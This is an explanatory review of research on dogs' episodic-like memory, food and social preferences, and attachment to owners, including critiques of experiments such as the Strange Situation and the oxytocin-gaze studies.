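### Why a memory test must be a surprise

Episodic memory is memory of particular events from one's own life, such as last week's dinner. It differs from knowing facts about one's life, as when people know where they were born but don't remember being born. In people, episodic memory usually comes with a sense of reliving the event, which psychologists call autonoetic consciousness. Researchers can't ask a dog whether it relives anything, so they use the term "episodic-like" for memory that passes behavioural tests, which don't show whether the animal relives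 the event.

An animal that expects a memory test can pass it without thinking back to the event. For example, a dog that expects to have to copy its owner can prepare to touch an umbrella as soon as it sees her touch it, and then only has to remember to do so. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* explains that an animal with no reason to expect a test can't prepare in this way. It has to recall what it happened to notice at the time.

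*Pet dogs seem to watch, recall* (Brulliard, 2016) describes how Claudia Fugazza and two colleagues created such a surprise in 2016. They trained 17 pet dogs to copy an owner's action on the command "Do it!". The owners then kept performing actions but told the dogs to lie down instead of copying them, until the dogs lay down without being told. In the test, the owner performed an action, the dog lay down, and a minute later the owner said "Do it!". About 60% of the dogs copied the action. When the owner waited an hour, about 35% did.

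The command seems to have surprised the dogs, since Scientific American reports that they looked at their owners for longer than before. Brulliard reports that in an earlier study by Fugazza's team, the dogs expected the command, and nearly all of them copied the action even after an hour. Fugazza interprets the lower success after a surprise as a sign of episodic-like memory, because human episodic memory also fades quickly. But the surprised dogs had just learned to lie down after a demonstration, and this habit may have interfered with copying.

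The psychologist Jonathon Crystal raised a more serious objection. Earlier in the dogs' training, an imitation test had always followed a demonstration, so the dogs may still have been memorising demonstrations in case they were tested. Clive Wynne, who studies dog behaviour at Arizona State University, made a similar point to Brulliard. Horowitz was puzzled that more than a third of the dogs failed after only a minute, since she would expect the ability to be common to the species.

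### Asking dogs to repeat themselves

In *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs*, Fugazza, Pongrácz and colleagues (2020) answered Crystal's objection by testing dogs outside training. They taught ten dogs to repeat their own last action on the command "Repeat!". The dogs succeeded on 84% of trials with the actions used in training, and on 73% with other actions they knew but had never been asked to repeat.

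In the surprise test, the owner sat at home or outdoors with a phone or a book and appeared to ignore the dog. When the dog did something easy to identify, such as drinking or jumping on the sofa, the owner called it over and said "Repeat!" In another version, the dog could explore four new objects, including a doll and a plush toy. The researchers also tested both versions after a delay. The table compares the results with those from 2016.

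| Delay before the command | Copied a person's action (17 dogs, 2016) | Repeated an everyday action (10 dogs, 2020) | Repeated an action with a new object (10 dogs, 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 seconds | Not tested | 7 dogs | 7 dogs |
| 20 seconds | Not tested | 7 dogs | 7 dogs |
| 1 minute | About 60% | 6 dogs | 5 dogs |
| 1 hour | About 35% | 3 dogs | 4 dogs |

None of the dogs repeated the action when their owners called them over and released them without a command, or when the owners said a meaningless word, so the dogs weren't just doing what they always did in that place. To rule out unintended cues, the researchers had each owner say "Repeat!" without knowing what the dog had just done, and all ten dogs still repeated the action.

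The results after short delays are fairly convincing, but the one-hour results are much weaker. Each dog had one try at each delay, and three of ten succeeded after an hour, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Some of the successes could also be lucky guesses. A dog that hears "Repeat!" knows that it should do something, and it may lie down because that often pleases people. The meaningless word does not control for this, because it isn't a command to act. A better check would be to compare what each dog did after the command with what it had done before one of its other tests. If those actions matched nearly as often as actions from the same test, guessing would explain much of the success.

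The dogs may also have come to expect the command in later tests. The researchers gave each dog only one trial of each kind to prevent this, but two versions and four delays still made eight trials. By the last few, a dog might have learned that when its owner called it over after it had done something, the owner would probably ask it to repeat the action.

Dogs may succeed less often after longer delays because they forget, but *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* suggests that the command also becomes more ambiguous as time passes. A dog that has spent an hour in its crate and then walked back to the sofa could reasonably take "Repeat!" to mean something it has done since the original action.

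Place mattered too. Four dogs did something in the living room and heard the command 20 seconds later in the garden or on a terrace, and none repeated the action. People also tend to remember events less well away from where they happened. But four dogs is a very small sample, and a dog that had jumped on the sofa may have had no sofa to jump on outside.

A second laboratory has confirmed that dogs can learn to repeat their actions. For *Do That Again! Memory for Self-Performed Actions in Dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Allison Scagel and Eduardo Mercado taught three dogs to repeat what they had just done when they heard "again" and saw a hand gesture. In *Dogs can be prompted to repeat their recent actions* (2022), Scagel says that the dogs could also respond to the cue by repeating actions they had never been asked to repeat before. Two of the dogs belonged to the researchers, according to the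 University at Buffalo's *Study* (2022).

### Whose action was it?

The 2016 experiment tested memory for what someone else did, so it provides little evidence about a dog's sense of itself. The 2020 experiment provides more. The simplest explanation of its results is that a recent action leaves a trace in the dog's memory and the command prompts the dog to repeat it. The richest is that the dog remembers being on the sofa and knows that it was the one who jumped. Fugazza and colleagues do not claim that dogs have autonoetic consciousness or a concept of themselves. This caution is sensible, since they also cite evidence of episodic-like memory in rats and pigeons. *Memory for own actions in parrots* adds that researchers have documented memory for past actions in dolphins, primates and pinnipeds, the group that includes seals.

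One part of the 2020 study mixed the dogs' actions with their owners'. On some trials the dog acted and then had to repeat its own action, and on others the owner acted and the dog had to copy it. The dogs succeeded 88% of the time. But they didn't need to remember who had done what, because the right answer was always the most recent action. Even when a dog had to copy its owner and then repeat itself, both commands called for the same action.

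In a harder version of the test, the dog would spin, the owner would touch a cone, and the owner would then say either "Repeat!" or "Do it!". A dog that spun on "Repeat!" and touched the cone on "Do it!" would have to remember which action was its own. But it would not need to know how long ago it had spun, or to think of itself as having a past.

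## Do dogs have preferences of their own?

A dog can want something without remembering its past or thinking about itself, so preferences are easier to test than selfhood. But a claim that a dog prefers sausage to biscuit can mean at least four things:

- It approaches sausage more than biscuit, perhaps only because sausage smells stronger.
- It chooses sausage consistently, even when the researcher swaps the two foods' positions.
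- It will pay for sausage by running further, working harder or giving up something else.
- It endorses the preference on reflection. Someone who checks his phone in bed every night may wish he didn't want to, so he has the preference without endorsing it.

Experiments can test whether a dog approaches something, chooses it consistently, and will work or give something up to get it. They can't test whether the dog endorses that preference, because it would have to judge its own wants and report the judgment. A dog that presses a soundboard button for a walk is at most expressing a want.

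Dogs can notice the better of two options and still not choose it. *Domestic dogs gaze and behaviour in 2 alternative choice tasks* (2023) describes five experiments in which 49 pet dogs chose between two foods of unequal value. They looked longer at the better food but chose it only slightly more often than chance. This may be because a dog that likes both foods doesn't care much which one it gets.

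Researchers also need a rule for how many choices make a preference. *The behaviour of overweight dogs shows similarity with personality traits* counted a food as preferred if the dog ate it at least seven times out of ten. A dog choosing at random would pick one of the two foods that often about 34% of the time. Requiring at least nine out of ten would cut that to about 2%.

### Food or petting

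In a concurrent-choice test, a dog can move freely between two options while the researcher records which one it goes to first and how long it stays near each. Erica Feuerbacher and Clive Wynne used this method in a 2014 study of food and petting. Each dog first learned that one person gave food and another gave petting, and then had five sessions of five minutes each. In the first session, both people rewarded the dog whenever it was near them. Over the next three sessions, the person with food gave it every 15 seconds, then every minute, then not at all. In the last session, food was freely available again.

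Scientific American's *The data is in* describes how a former stray called Raleigh divided his time between a person who fed him and a person who petted him. When food was plentiful, he stayed with the person who fed him. When food was due only every 15 seconds, he left that person after about 8 seconds, before the first piece was due, and spent the rest of the 300-second session being petted. He may have concluded that there was no food, so this doesn't show that he preferred petting to slow food. When food became plentiful again, he went back to it. The simplest explanation is that Raleigh left whoever had stopped rewarding him, and the richest is that he compared what the two people offered and went to the one he wanted more.

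Other dogs were less interested in petting. *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation to their owner/caregiver* (Isernia, Wynne and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the pet dogs in the 2014 study preferred food and often stayed away from the person offering petting even when the food stopped. Shelter dogs switched to petting much more readily. Pet dogs behaved more like shelter dogs when their owner petted them in an unfamiliar place. A dog's choice may therefore depend as much on how secure it feels as on how much it likes petting in general.

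The 2014 comparison also favored food over the owner, because the dogs had gone at least an hour without food but no more than ten minutes without their owner. Isernia and colleagues tried to correct this by leaving each of ten pet dogs at home without company or food for at least four hours. The owner then put down the dog's usual meal and stood nearby, petting and praising the dog whenever it came close. Each dog had four one-minute trials.

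The dogs went to their owner first on 70% of trials, which did not differ significantly from chance, and divided their time about equally between owner and food. With only ten dogs, the study could easily have missed a real preference. Six hand-reared wolves chose food first on 75% of trials, but their food was sausage, a rare treat, while the dogs' was an ordinary meal.

The longer separation seems to have made little difference. When Isernia and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 data, they found that dogs had spent 44% of the first minute with their owner, close to the 50% in the new study. Over the full five minutes, the dogs had spent less than 10% of the time with their owner. A one-minute test and a five-minute test can therefore give opposite impressions of the same dog, perhaps because it greets its owner and then eats.

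According to *Treats or Affection?* (2025), about 80% of the world's dogs are free-ranging, which means they breed freely and live without direct human supervision. *Food, Affection and Gaze* (2025) tested 150 free-ranging dogs in India, which depend heavily on food from people, and found that they prioritized high-energy food over social contact with strangers. When these dogs avoid a stranger's hand, they may be acting out of caution rather than dislike of petting, since people can also be a threat to them.

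### Petting or praise

Feuerbacher and Wynne also compared petting with spoken praise in *Shut up and pet me!* (2015). Shelter dogs and pet dogs all preferred petting, and pet dogs did so whether the rewards came from strangers or from their owner. In a second experiment, where dogs had only one option at a time, they spent no more time near a person who praised them than near a person who ignored them. They showed no sign of tiring of petting over eight three-minute sessions.

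Feuerbacher and Wynne suggest that dogs probably have to learn to value praise. If so, "good dog" may be worth little to a dog that has never heard it just before getting food or petting.

Cook, Berns and colleagues got a more favourable result for praise in 2016. They trained 15 dogs to lie still in an MRI scanner and to associate different objects with food, praise from their owner or nothing. They then compared the responses of the caudate, the reward-related region Berns had studied in his earlier scans. According to AKC's *Do dogs prefer praise or food*, most of the dogs responded about equally to the food and praise signals, while four responded more to praise and two more to food. A second experiment, in which the researchers sometimes withheld the praise, supported these results.

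Outside the scanner, the dogs repeatedly chose in a Y-shaped maze between a bowl of food and their owner, who petted them. In Emory Magazine's *A Dog's Dilemma*, Berns says that each dog's caudate response correlated with its choices, though most dogs alternated between food and owner. Only one dog, a terrier mix called Ozzie, chose food every time, according to Emory University's *A dog's dilemma* (2016).

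Only four of the 15 dogs had a clearly stronger response to praise than to food, so Discover overstated the finding when it reported that most dogs prefer praise. The match between the dogs' scans and their choices is more important, because it suggests that the differences between dogs were real. A dog that merely kept turning left in the maze would not be expected to show a matching pattern in the scanner.

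The scans don't establish that praise alone was rewarding. The maze offered petting, so the praise signal may have predicted an owner's attention more generally. The dogs had also trained extensively with their owners, which may have taught them to value praise. Like the earlier scans, these measured anticipation of a reward, which is different from enjoyment of it.

### What will a dog pay?

A dog that crosses the room for one bowl when another is nearer probably cares which it gets, while a dog that takes the nearer bowl may hardly care. Researchers can measure how strong the preference is by increasing the distance or the effort until the dog gives up.

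Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, tested whether dogs would rather work for food than get it free. They offered 38 pet dogs equal amounts of food on an open tray and in a snuffle mat, a fabric mat that dogs search with their noses. The dogs were willing to work for food while free food was available, but didn't prefer to. A dog whose owner replaces its bowl with a puzzle feeder might therefore not have chosen the feeder itself.

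*Representation of rewards differing in their hedonic valence in the caudate nucleus* also compared dogs' effort with their brain activity. The dogs learned that one sound meant ham and another meant a plain fibre biscuit, and then had to unwrap a parcel. The caudate's response to the two sounds correlated with how well the dogs did on the task. The simplest explanation is that a signal for better food excites a dog and makes it move faster. The richest explanation is that the dog expects ham in particular and thinks it is worth the extra work.

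### Cheese alone or cheese with carrot

Dogs do not always prefer more food. In *Suboptimal choice by dogs*, Pattison and Zentall (2014) tested ten dogs that ate both cheese and carrot when offered them separately. Nine preferred a piece of cheese alone to a piece of cheese with a piece of carrot. Psychologists call this the less-is-better effect. People show it too, for instance when they value a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a larger set that includes those 24 and some broken ones.

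In *More evidence that less is better* (2018), Chase and George repeated the test with nine dogs, using cheese, chicken or hot dog as the treat, to see whether the dogs judged each handful by its average quality. If a treat is worth 10 to a dog and a piece of carrot 2, a dog would value the two together at 12 by adding, but only 6 by averaging. The table compares what each rule predicts with what the dogs chose.

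| Choice | Adding predicts | Averaging predicts | What the dogs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, or treat with carrot | Treat with carrot | Treat alone | Treat alone, 72% and then 87% of the time |
| One treat, or two | Two | No preference | Two, 69% |
| Carrot, or carrot with treat | Carrot with treat | Carrot with treat | Carrot with treat, 89% |

Neither rule predicts all three results. Adding doesn't predict the dogs' choice when the carrot comes with the treat, and averaging doesn't explain why they preferred two treats to one. Chase and George therefore conclude only that dogs judge a handful of food partly by its average quality.

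They also consider a simpler explanation. Most trials offered a treat in one hand and carrot in the other, which may have taught the dogs that a hand holding carrot was the worse choice. The order of events supports this, since five of the nine dogs took the treat with carrot on their first opportunity, and the preference for the treat alone grew stronger between the two experiments. But the dogs could also have learned that they didn't enjoy the combination, especially if they ate the carrot last.

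Hunger may also matter. Zentall reports in *What Suboptimal Choice Tells Us About the Control of Behavior* that pigeons showed the effect after four hours without food but not after about 24. According to Scientific American's *When Eating, Less Can Be More*, Dakotah, the only dog in the 2014 study that preferred cheese with carrot, had lived for years as a stray. His history might explain his choice, but one dog isn't enough evidence to establish that.

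Zentall attributes the effect to a rule of thumb that usually works well in nature. De Carvalho, Santos and colleagues object that some of the rules he proposes are confused or inconsistent, and that a useful rule must be clearly defined. The dogs also may not have made a mistake. Many people like both mustard and ice cream but wouldn't want them together, and a well-fed dog loses little by turning down a piece of carrot. The result shows that dogs don't simply maximise the amount of food they get, but they could still have real preferences.

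### Individual tastes and how long they last

Dogs differ a good deal in what they like. *Incentive motivation in pet dogs* let 16 dogs see and smell three foods under wire grids and recorded which grid each dog attended to longest. Seven dogs favoured sausage, five cheese and four a liver treat. One dog spent only 34% of its time at the grids on its favourite, barely more than an equal share, while another spent 76%. Given a choice between the same food every time and a varied reward, six dogs preferred variety, six preferred the constant food and four had no clear preference.

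Some dogs' preferences are steady over a few tests. In the study by Isernia and colleagues, the time that five of the ten dogs spent with their owner stayed within a ten-second range across all four trials. Some dogs went only to their owner and others only to the food, so individual dogs had strong preferences even though the group had no overall preference. The trials were too close together to show whether a dog's preferences last for years.

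Preferences can also change within a day or over a series of tests. The dogs in *Incentive motivation in pet dogs* became more interested in variety as testing went on. *Food preferences of similarly raised and kept captive dogs and wolves* reports that the animals chose chicks about 30% of the time after a meal, but 18% when they had not eaten. An animal may therefore choose differently because its hunger or boredom has changed, rather than because its character is unstable.

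### Using preference tests to improve dogs' lives

On Dawkins's definition, an animal's welfare depends on its health and on whether it has what it wants. Preference tests help show what it wants. In a paired-stimulus assessment, a researcher offers an animal two items at a time, gives it only the one it chooses, and ranks the items by how often the animal chooses each. *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs* notes that researchers use such tests to compare foods, toys and living conditions. *Research*, Feuerbacher's summary of her work, lists a 2024 study of which toys and scents shelter dogs prefer.

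A preference ranking can mislead a shelter if the test includes only poor options, since a dog may prefer one dull toy to another and want neither. An option that ranks lower may also still matter to the dog. In *Evaluating the accuracy of facial expressions as emotion indicators across contexts*, 23 of 25 dogs preferred food to a toy, but that result doesn't justify taking away their toys. Dogs may also want things that harm them, such as chocolate, which is poisonous to them. Whether a dog's wants give people a reason to satisfy them is a moral question that people can't answer with a preference test.

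### Possession and ownership

A dog that wants a ball may also treat the ball as its own. Researchers distinguish possession from property. An animal possesses an object while it physically controls the object and others respect that control. The object is the animal's property if others leave it alone even when the animal is elsewhere. Many species respect possession, but there is no clear evidence that any animal other than humans recognises property. Some primates also value an object more once they have it.

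In 2026 researchers argued that dogs are a good species in which to look for an understanding of ownership. Wolves often let a pack member keep small prey whatever its rank, so dogs may have inherited some respect for possession. People probably used early dogs to guard camps, where knowing what belonged to whom would have helped. Pet dogs now live with rules about which food, toys and furniture they may use, and many owners believe that their dog owns certain toys. The researchers were proposing a topic for study and reported no finding that dogs understand ownership.

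Researchers could test this idea in homes with several dogs, but a dog may leave a toy alone only because a dominant housemate wants it. A stricter test would use a toy that belongs to a lower-ranking dog. With that dog out of the house and nobody watching, researchers could check whether the dominant dog avoids the toy more than an identical one that neither dog has used. If it does, it might be avoiding a smell it associates with being scolded, so researchers would also need to know how people reacted when it took the toy before.

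## Do dogs form relationships with particular individuals?

A dog that leaves its food to be petted by its owner might do the same for any friendly person. To have a relationship with its owner, a dog must treat that person differently from other people and keep doing so over time.

Dogs can at least tell familiar people apart. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* (2020) describes an experiment in which dogs had to choose between their caregiver and another person they knew well. They succeeded even when they could see only the two people's faces, though they had trouble with projected photographs. But recognising a person does not show that a dog cares whether that person stays or goes.

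### Four signs of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their main caregiver, usually the mother. Horn, Huber and Range (2013), in *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs*, list four kinds of behaviour that distinguish attachment from other affectionate bonds:

- staying close to the person and resisting separation
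- distress when separated against one's will
- using the person as a secure base, which means exploring more confidently when they are there
- using the person as a safe haven, which means going to them for comfort when afraid

An animal can take comfort in company without being attached to its companion. Even an unfamiliar companion can help an animal recover from stress, and a familiar one helps more (Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues, 2020, *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*). When an animal is attached to a particular individual, losing that individual causes distress, and no other familiar individual can take its place.

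### The Strange Situation

In 1969 the psychologists Mary Ainsworth and Barbara Wittig devised the Strange Situation, a test that puts a young child under mild stress and records how the child responds to its caregiver and to a stranger. A common version for dogs has seven episodes of two minutes each:

1. The owner brings the dog into an unfamiliar room, reads for a minute and then plays with it.
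2. A stranger comes in, chats with the owner and plays with the dog. The owner slips out.
3. The dog is alone with the stranger.
4. The owner returns and the stranger leaves. The owner plays with the dog, then goes out again.
5. The dog is alone.
6. The stranger returns.
7. The owner returns and the stranger leaves.

An attached dog should wait at the door when its owner is out, greet its owner more warmly than a stranger, and play and explore more when its owner is there.

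In *Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Topál, Miklósi and colleagues (1998) concluded from tests of 51 dogs with their owners that adult dogs are attached to their owners much as children are to their parents. The dogs varied a good deal, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to describe each dog's relationship to people by its anxiety, acceptance and attachment, and to sort the dogs into five classes. Sex, age, breed and living conditions had no effect on most of the behaviours.

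Comparing how a dog treats its owner and a stranger can mislead, because a dog that likes everyone may treat both alike even if it is devoted to its owner. Cimarelli, Schindlbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs*, give the example of young guide dogs that hardly distinguished a stranger from the people who had raised and trained them. The dogs' bonds with those people may have been weak, or the dogs may have been so well socialised that a stranger was an adequate substitute. When the dogs were older, they clearly treated their blind owner differently from a stranger.

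### The problem of order

The owner is always the first person in the room with the dog, when the room is still new. Prato Previde, Custance and colleagues (2003), in *Is the dog-human relationship an attachment bond?*, tested 38 dogs and found that they explored more with their owner than with the stranger, but apparently because their curiosity faded as the test went on. The dogs' behaviour while their owners were away looked more like attachment. They scratched at the door, stared at the empty chair and spent longer with their owner's clothing than with the stranger's. But the researchers concluded that they couldn't prove attachment because the order of the test was fixed.

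Rehn, McGowan and Keeling (2013), in *Evaluating the Strange Situation Procedure (SSP)*, showed that the order of the test's episodes affects how much dogs explore. Twelve laboratory beagles took the test once with a familiar caretaker and a stranger, and once with two strangers. In the first test, they explored more with the caretaker than with the stranger. In the second, they explored more with the stranger who took the caretaker's part than with the other stranger, and about as much as they had with the caretaker. But the dogs reliably made more contact with the caretaker than with any of the strangers, so contact is the better measure of the relationship.

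In *A counterbalanced version of Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure*, Palmer and Custance (2008) tested 38 dogs and reversed the order of the episodes for some of them. The dogs still explored more when their owner was present than when they were alone or with only the stranger. They also played more then, both by themselves and with the stranger, and spent more time doing nothing. Curiosity fading during the test therefore can't be the whole explanation. But all four differences could arise because a dog watching the door for its owner has less time for anything else. The result might therefore reflect separation distress rather than show that dogs use their owner as a secure base.

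### Working for sausage

Horn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an owner's presence from the effect of encouragement. They gave 20 dogs toys filled with sausage and timed how long they worked at them over five minutes. Depending on the condition, the owner was out of the room, sitting silently in opaque sunglasses, or encouraging the dog. The dogs worked for longer when their owner was there, and encouragement made no significant difference.

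If distress were the cause, the dogs most upset by separation in an earlier test should have given up soonest. Horn and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two (−0.14), but with 20 dogs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.32, so distress may still explain part of the effect.

In a second experiment, with 26 dogs, a stranger sometimes took the owner's place. The dogs did not work longer with the stranger than with only the experimenter present. Horn and colleagues took this as evidence that only the owner gives security, but the direct comparison between a silent owner and a silent stranger was not significant (p = 0.088). The researchers suspected that the dogs found an unresponsive owner in dark glasses unnatural, because they spent a lot of time close to that owner.

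Cimarelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 dogs and let the silent person read a magazine and pet the dog if it came over. This time the dogs clearly worked for longer with their owner than with a stranger, whether or not the person encouraged them. In another test, of 24 dogs, a stranger's company was no better than being alone. This is the best evidence that owners give dogs a kind of security that strangers don't. A simpler possibility is that these dogs had learned to work on chews and toys when their owner was around, because that was when they usually got them.

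One result contradicted the expectation that dogs explore more when their owner is present. In the first experiment, dogs that had lived with the same family since puppyhood explored the room more with the stranger than with their owner, and in the second, dogs explored more alone than with their owner. Cimarelli and colleagues suggest that the dogs explored because they were distressed. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence from every study that counts exploration as a sign of security, including those that use the Strange Situation.

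The Strange Situation is also a poor test of the safe haven, because nothing in it is very frightening. Lenkei and colleagues credit a later study with showing that owners serve as a safe haven too. That study measured dogs' heart rates and behaviour under social stress.

### Attachment in half an hour

Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001), in *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, tested 60 dogs from two Hungarian shelters. The dogs lived in yards with 30 to 100 others and had little contact with people apart from the caretaker who fed them. A handler took each of 40 dogs aside for ten minutes on three consecutive days to pet, talk to, walk or play with it. Right after the last session, the dog took the Strange Situation test with the handler in the owner's role. The other 20 dogs took the test with two strangers.

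The handled dogs sought more contact with the handler when she came in, and stood at the door less while she was there. They had less contact with the stranger and were less likely to follow her out. Handling made no difference to how much they played or explored. Gácsi and colleagues conclude that the dogs had become attached in half an hour, and their explanation is that dogs deprived of human company are especially ready to form a bond.

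The researchers argued that a simple preference for a familiar person would not explain why the dogs stood at the door less. But a familiar person might calm a dog enough to keep it away from the door even if another familiar person could do the same. The test also took place minutes after the last session, so it could not show that the bond would last. If attachment is a lasting bond, these dogs showed only its early signs. The study is still useful to people thinking of adopting an adult dog, because it is evidence against the old belief that a dog must meet its owner as a puppy to bond with them.

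### Wolves raised by people

Researchers have raised wolves by hand to find out whether attachment to people arose with domestication. Topál and colleagues (2005) gave the Strange Situation test to wolves and dogs at 16 weeks. Each wolf had grown up in the home of its own human foster parent (Ujfalussy et al., 2017, *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans*). The dogs responded differently to their owner and a stranger, but the wolves did not.

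*Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves* (Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result from 10 wolves and 12 dogs that the researchers had raised in the same way. At 23 weeks, both species greeted, followed and touched a familiar caregiver more than a stranger. The wolves paced during the test, but paced less when the caregiver came back. The researchers note that Topál's wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before their test, while the dogs in that study still lived with their caregivers.

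Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023) object in *Comment on “Human-directed attachment behaviour in wolves...”* that an animal can tell two people apart and prefer one without being attached to either. The wolves crouched and tucked their tails when the stranger came in, so they may have preferred the caregiver because they feared the stranger. The test room was also familiar to them, though the Strange Situation depends on an unfamiliar place, and the same caregiver served as the attachment figure for every animal. Hansen Wheat and colleagues reply in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions within the field* that the wolves were measurably stressed despite the familiar room, and that this caregiver had spent more time with them than anyone else had.

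Lenkei and colleagues tested ten adult wolves outdoors on a leash, because it would be unsafe to shut a stranger in a room with an adult wolf. The wolves whined, panted and moved about more when their handler left than when a stranger did, and they pulled harder towards the handler. But the stranger held the leash whenever the handler left, so the wolves may have been reacting to the stranger and not to the separation. The researchers doubt this, since the wolves showed few signs of stress while both people stood beside them.

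Some wolves evidently form strong preferences for particular people. Whether those preferences count as attachment depends on how many of the four criteria an animal must meet and in what kind of test. The dispute is more about the origin of dogs' bonds than about whether dogs have them.

### Oxytocin and the long look

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants. *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (Nagasawa et al., 2015) proposed that dogs and people raise each other's oxytocin by looking at each other. When dogs gazed at their owners, the owners' oxytocin rose. The owners became more affectionate, and the dogs' oxytocin rose in turn. Hand-raised wolves did not have this effect. When the researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses in a second experiment, the dogs gazed at their owners more, and the owners' oxytocin rose.

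MacLean and Hare, in *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, called this the strongest test yet of such a feedback loop. But the experiments leave several gaps in the loop. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in a commentary on the paper, point out that the dogs and wolves differed in ways other than species, so the comparison cannot show that the loop evolved with domestication. In the first experiment, oxytocin rose only in the dogs that gazed longest and in their owners. Nobody had assigned those dogs to gaze, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much petting they got. The spray increased gazing only in female dogs, according to Asian Scientist's *Can’t Ignore Those Puppy Dog Eyes?*

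The same laboratory later repeated part of the second experiment with Japanese breeds, which are genetically closer to wolves. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior*, report that the spray again made dogs gaze more at their owners. Two strangers were in the room, which made the test more stressful, and Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) ask in a commentary whether the oxytocin had more to do with coping with stress than with the pleasure of company.

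The most important comparison for attachment is between the owner and another person the dog knows. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier studies had found that oxytocin rose after friendly contact, but had not established whether the rise was specific to the owner. If a cuddle from a neighbour has the same effect, the hormone indicates friendly contact rather than a bond with a particular person.

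### Bonds between dogs, and grief

Dogs seem to have a different kind of relationship with the dogs they live with than with their human caregivers. *Intraspecific and Interspecific Attachment between Cohabitant Dogs and Human Caregivers* found that most dogs met the criteria for an infant's attachment with their caregiver, but not with the other dog in their home. Their behaviour towards the other dog was more like that of human siblings. Mariti, Carlone and colleagues (2014), in *Intraspecific attachment in adult domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, tested 22 pairs of dogs that shared a home and did not find full evidence of attachment, though the other dog's company made isolation easier to bear.

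Gácsi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a familiar caretaker reduced dogs' stress in a strange place, but a familiar dog did not. Lenkei and colleagues cite a study in which an unfamiliar female dog quietened separated puppies as effectively as their own mother did, which suggests that even a mother may be replaceable in some respects.

Owners often report that a dog grieves when another dog in the home dies. Federica Uccheddu and colleagues surveyed 426 Italian owners in 2022, and 86% had noticed changes in the surviving dog. Many said it wanted more attention, played less or ate less. The changes were greater if the two dogs had been friendly, but did not depend on how long they had lived together.

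The surviving dog may miss the dead dog in particular, or it may be reacting to other changes in the household. Walks and meals may happen at different times, and the owner may be miserable. In the survey, owners who grieved more also reported more changes in their dog, perhaps because the dog responded to their grief or because they projected that grief onto the dog. A better study would film dogs before and after a companion's death and compare them with dogs whose companion had only gone to stay elsewhere. A dog that missed its companion should be just as upset in either case, at least at first, since nothing suggests that dogs understand death.

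### Rescue, jealousy and taking sides

Stories of dogs saving their owners suggest that a dog can care about what happens to a person. Joshua Van Bourg, Jordan Patterson and Clive Wynne tested this in 2020 with 60 pet dogs. The owner sat inside a large box with a lightweight door and called out in distress, and 20 of the dogs opened it. Only 19 opened the same box to get food, so many dogs probably couldn't work out how to open it. When the owner sat in the box and calmly read aloud, 16 dogs opened it.

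Most of the dogs that rescued their owner may therefore have wanted only to be with them. Eight dogs whined when their owner sounded distressed, and the only other dog that whined did so for food, so the owner's state did affect them. They may have become distressed themselves, as a baby cries when it hears another baby crying, without understanding that the owner needed help.

Christine Harris and Caroline Prouvost tested dogs for jealousy in 2014. They asked the owners of 36 dogs to ignore their dog while they made a fuss of a toy dog that barked and wagged its tail, made a fuss of a plastic pumpkin, or read aloud from a children's book. With the toy dog, 78% of the dogs pushed at or touched their owner, compared with 42% for the pumpkin and 22% for the book. A quarter snapped at the toy dog. But most also sniffed its rear, so they may have taken it for a real dog and reacted to an intruder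 rather than out of jealousy.

In 2021 Amalia Bastos and colleagues hid a toy dog behind a barrier while the owner seemed to stroke it. Dogs pulled harder on the leash towards their owner than when the owner stroked a fleece-covered cylinder, which suggests that they kept the hidden scene in mind. But a dog could want its owner's attention, and want it more when another dog is getting it, without understanding that its owner and the other dog have a relationship.

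Dogs might also judge people by how they treat others. In a 2015 experiment by Hitomi Chijiiwa and colleagues, dogs watched their owner struggle to open a container and ask someone for help. If that person refused, the dogs tended to take food from a bystander instead, but they did not favour people who had helped. The dogs may have judged the refusal unkind or grown wary of someone they linked with their owner's frustration.

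In a more recent experiment, from 2025, Hoi-Lam Jim and colleagues let 40 pet dogs watch one person feed another dog and a second person refuse to feed it. The dogs did not prefer the generous person afterwards, even once they had interacted with both people themselves. This result doesn't directly conflict with the earlier experiment, since dogs may care how people treat their owner but not how people treat a strange dog. But dogs certainly learn who feeds them, so the lack of a preference even after direct experience suggests that the test may not have been sensitive enough.

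### Does attachment require understanding?

A dog can be attached to someone without thinking of them as a subject, a being with feelings and a point of view. Children show attachment in the Strange Situation at about a year old, months before they begin to recognise themselves in a mirror. A toddler may also be inconsolable when one particular blanket is missing, and refuse an identical new one, without thinking that the blanket has feelings.

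There is good evidence that dogs become attached to a particular person. They seek contact with their owners, protest when their owners leave and work longer in their company, and a stranger is a poor substitute. Cimarelli and colleagues found this security even in former shelter dogs, many of them adopted as adults, that had all lived with their owners for at least four months. Dogs could produce the results on rescue, jealousy and taking sides without thinking of their owners as subjects, although they may think of them that way. Whether dogs understand what people see and know is a separate question, since a dog might understand a good deal about strangers without being attached to them.

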